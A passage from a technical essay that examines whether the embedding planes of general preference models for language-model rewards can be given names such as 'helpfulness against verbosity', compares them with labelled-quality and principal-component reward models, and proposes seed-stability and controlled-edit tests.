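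The evidence is strongest for the second plane. Strang and colleagues averaged its scores for each pair of types and compared the result with a published chart of type advantages. The two tables look much alike, though the paper reports no numerical measure of agreement. Because the chart comes from outside the data, the comparison could have shown that the label was wrong. The release-date pattern has no such check, and it describes only one plane's contribution to the score, which a difference in speed may outweigh.

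Even a well-determined plane may not represent a separate trade-off. The third plane is well determined, but its scores, like those of the first, depend mainly on the difference in speed. The first plane captures the rough effect of speed and the third corrects it, so giving each plane its own name would count speed twice.

A single attribute can spread over several planes whenever its effect is not a simple difference between the two players' values. Strang and colleagues analyze a version of the troop-allocation game Blotto in which one combined number for each player decides every match. As that number rises from its lowest to its highest value, the points cover half a turn around the origin in the first plane, one and a half turns in the second and two and a half in the third. In the idealized case with many players and equal scores for all wins, these planes hold about 81%, 9% and 3%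 of the total squared score. All three represent the same attribute and a perfect ranking, even though the points circle the origin in the second and third.

In another version of Blotto, the three battlefields are interchangeable, so the planes come in groups of three with equal weights. Strang and colleagues give a sensible interpretation of each of the first three planes, for example that concentrating on one battlefield beats splitting troops between two, which beats spreading them over all three, which beats concentrating on one. But they acknowledge that the planes can be mixed freely, so being able to interpret a plane is not evidence that the scores determine it uniquely.

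### Named planes in language models

Zhang and colleagues say that GPM discovers such dimensions automatically. Under the heading "Automatic Subspace Discovery", they write that each pair of coordinates can capture a distinct aspect of preferences, such as helpfulness, correctness or style, and that the scale gate adjusts how important each aspect is depending on the prompt.

The GPM experiments don't test whether the dimensions can be interpreted. They measure how accurately GPM predicts preferences and how well it trains other models, and neither result depends on whether a plane corresponds to a recognizable quality. A plot of learned embeddings shows cycles of three, four and five items arranged around a circle, as the geometry implies, but it doesn't link any plane to a quality.

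The model's perfect accuracy on cycles built from honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness isn't evidence that its dimensions can be interpreted either. One plane can represent any three-item cycle, so the model did not need a separate plane for each criterion.

The results with and without the scale gate are slightly more relevant. Averaged over the four sizes of GPM, removing the gate lowers accuracy by less than a point in three of the four comparisons and raises it in the other. Weighting planes by prompt may be useful, but we can't infer from this what the planes represent. Zhang and colleagues could have checked whether the gate gives similar weights to similar prompts, or whether the planes correlate with the ratings they already had for UltraFeedback's four criteria.

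Umer and colleagues are more specific. They say that the three planes of their GPM specialize in roughly distinguishable pairs of qualities:

- helpfulness against verbosity
- factual accuracy against fluency
- safety against directness

These names appear in a footnote, and neither the paper nor its appendix explains how Umer and colleagues chose them. The appendix has no correlations with rated qualities, no examples of responses that score high or low in a plane, and no comparison between separately trained GPMs. Without this evidence, the names are best treated as a hypothesis.

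Because all the plane weights are 1 in the experiments, we can mix the planes without changing any prediction. If a version of the model had one plane for safety and another for accuracy, a different version with exactly the same scores would blend the two. Which version training produces may depend on the random starting values and the details of the optimizer. Mixing would also change the shares of variance that the drift monitor tracks.

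The scores don't justify naming two opposed qualities within a plane, even if the weights are distinct. If the first axis were helpfulness and the second verbosity, rotating the plane by 45 degrees would give two axes that each combine both qualities, without changing the predictions.

Umer and colleagues got longer answers when they normalized all the planes together. This fits the idea that one plane is related to length, since the plane with the largest scores may have favored long answers. But several planes may also have favored them to different degrees. Verbosity is the easiest of the six named qualities to check, since it only requires counting the words in each response, but the paper reports no correlation between length and any plane.

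The gains by category don't clearly support the names. The largest gain over the best iterative method was in coding on MT-Bench, and in math and data analysis on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. Umer and colleagues suggest that GPM's planes carry enough information to tell good reasoning from bad. They may be right, but it is hard to see how planes for verbosity, fluency and directness would do that.

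### Labeled qualities and principal components

Other reward models fix the meaning of their dimensions in advance. ArmoRM (Wang et al., 2024) is trained on ratings of separate qualities, such as helpfulness. It gives a response one score per quality, then combines the scores into a single reward with weights that depend on the prompt. The helpfulness score predicts the helpfulness ratings, and anyone can check it against ratings left out of training. But if raters give longer answers higher marks for helpfulness, the score will reflect length too.

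Zhang and colleagues object that these models usually need ratings on several dimensions, while GPM needs only ordinary pairwise choices. They also note that such a model adds up single-number rewards. For any one prompt, the sum is also a single number, so the model cannot represent cyclic preferences.

A third approach, used in Decomposed Reward Models (Luo et al., 2025), is principal component analysis. For each training pair, it subtracts the hidden state of the rejected response from that of the preferred one. It then finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction serves as a separate reward.

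Principal component analysis needs no ratings of individual qualities, and its directions are unique up to sign if each explains a different amount of variation. But a unique direction can combine several qualities. If more accurate responses also tend to be longer, the first component may well mix accuracy with length. The second component must be perpendicular to that mixture, although real qualities need not be perpendicular to one another.

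| Model | What sets the dimensions | Freedom left | Can represent cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled qualities | Ratings of each quality | None, if the ratings are fixed | No |
| Principal components | Largest variation between chosen and rejected responses | Sign of each direction | No |
| GPM, distinct weights | Fit to pairwise choices | Rotation within each plane | Yes |
| GPM, equal weights | Fit to pairwise choices | Rotation and mixing of planes | Yes |

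The rows for principal components and GPM give the freedom that remains in the best case, with enough data.

A model can have labelled dimensions and still represent cycles. It could use rated qualities as the coordinates and learn only how they interact, through a shared matrix like the Σ of Duan and colleagues. With ratings h for honesty and u for usefulness, one term of the score would be c (h_i u_j − u_i h_j). The ratings fix the axes, so the learned number c has a definite meaning. If c is positive, honesty gives response i a larger advantage when response j is more useful. Such a model would miss any quality that nobody rated.

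### A test for the names

One way to test whether a GPM's planes can be interpreted is to measure how stable they are across training runs. Researchers would train several GPMs on the same data, changing only the random seed, and give them the same new prompts, each with many responses. For every pair of responses, they would record what each plane adds to the score. They would compare these contributions rather than the coordinates, because rotating a plane changes only its coordinates.

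The order of the planes is arbitrary, so the researchers would first use some of the prompts to match each plane in one model with the most similar plane in another. They would then measure the agreement on the remaining prompts. As a baseline, they would randomly mix the planes of each model in ways that leave its total scores unchanged. If the trained planes agree no better across seeds than the mixed ones, the division into planes arose by chance during training, even if the models make nearly identical predictions.

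The other experiment changes one quality of a response at a time. An editor makes the response longer without adding information, inserts a factual error without changing the length, or makes a refusal more direct while keeping its content. Human raters then confirm that the intended quality changed and the others did not. The researchers must also write down beforehand which plane each edit should affect.

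Comparing an edited response only with its original could miss an effect of the edit. If the edit changes the length of the response's vector in some plane but not its direction, the two versions score zero against each other in that plane, even though their scores against other responses differ. Detecting such an effect requires comparing both versions with a common set of responses to the same prompt.

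If a plane is correctly named "helpfulness against verbosity", adding padding to a response should move its embedding a lot in that plane, and inserting a factual error should move it only a little. Padding should also move the embedding in the same direction for most kinds of prompt. The name is wrong if the effect of padding is spread across all three planes, or if it reverses between prompts about code and prompts about history.

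The two experiments can give different results, because a plane might pass the editing test in one model and have no counterpart in a model trained with another seed. The plane's name would still be useful for monitoring a policy trained on that GPM, as long as the GPM's parameters stay fixed, but it would not describe a dimension of people's preferences.
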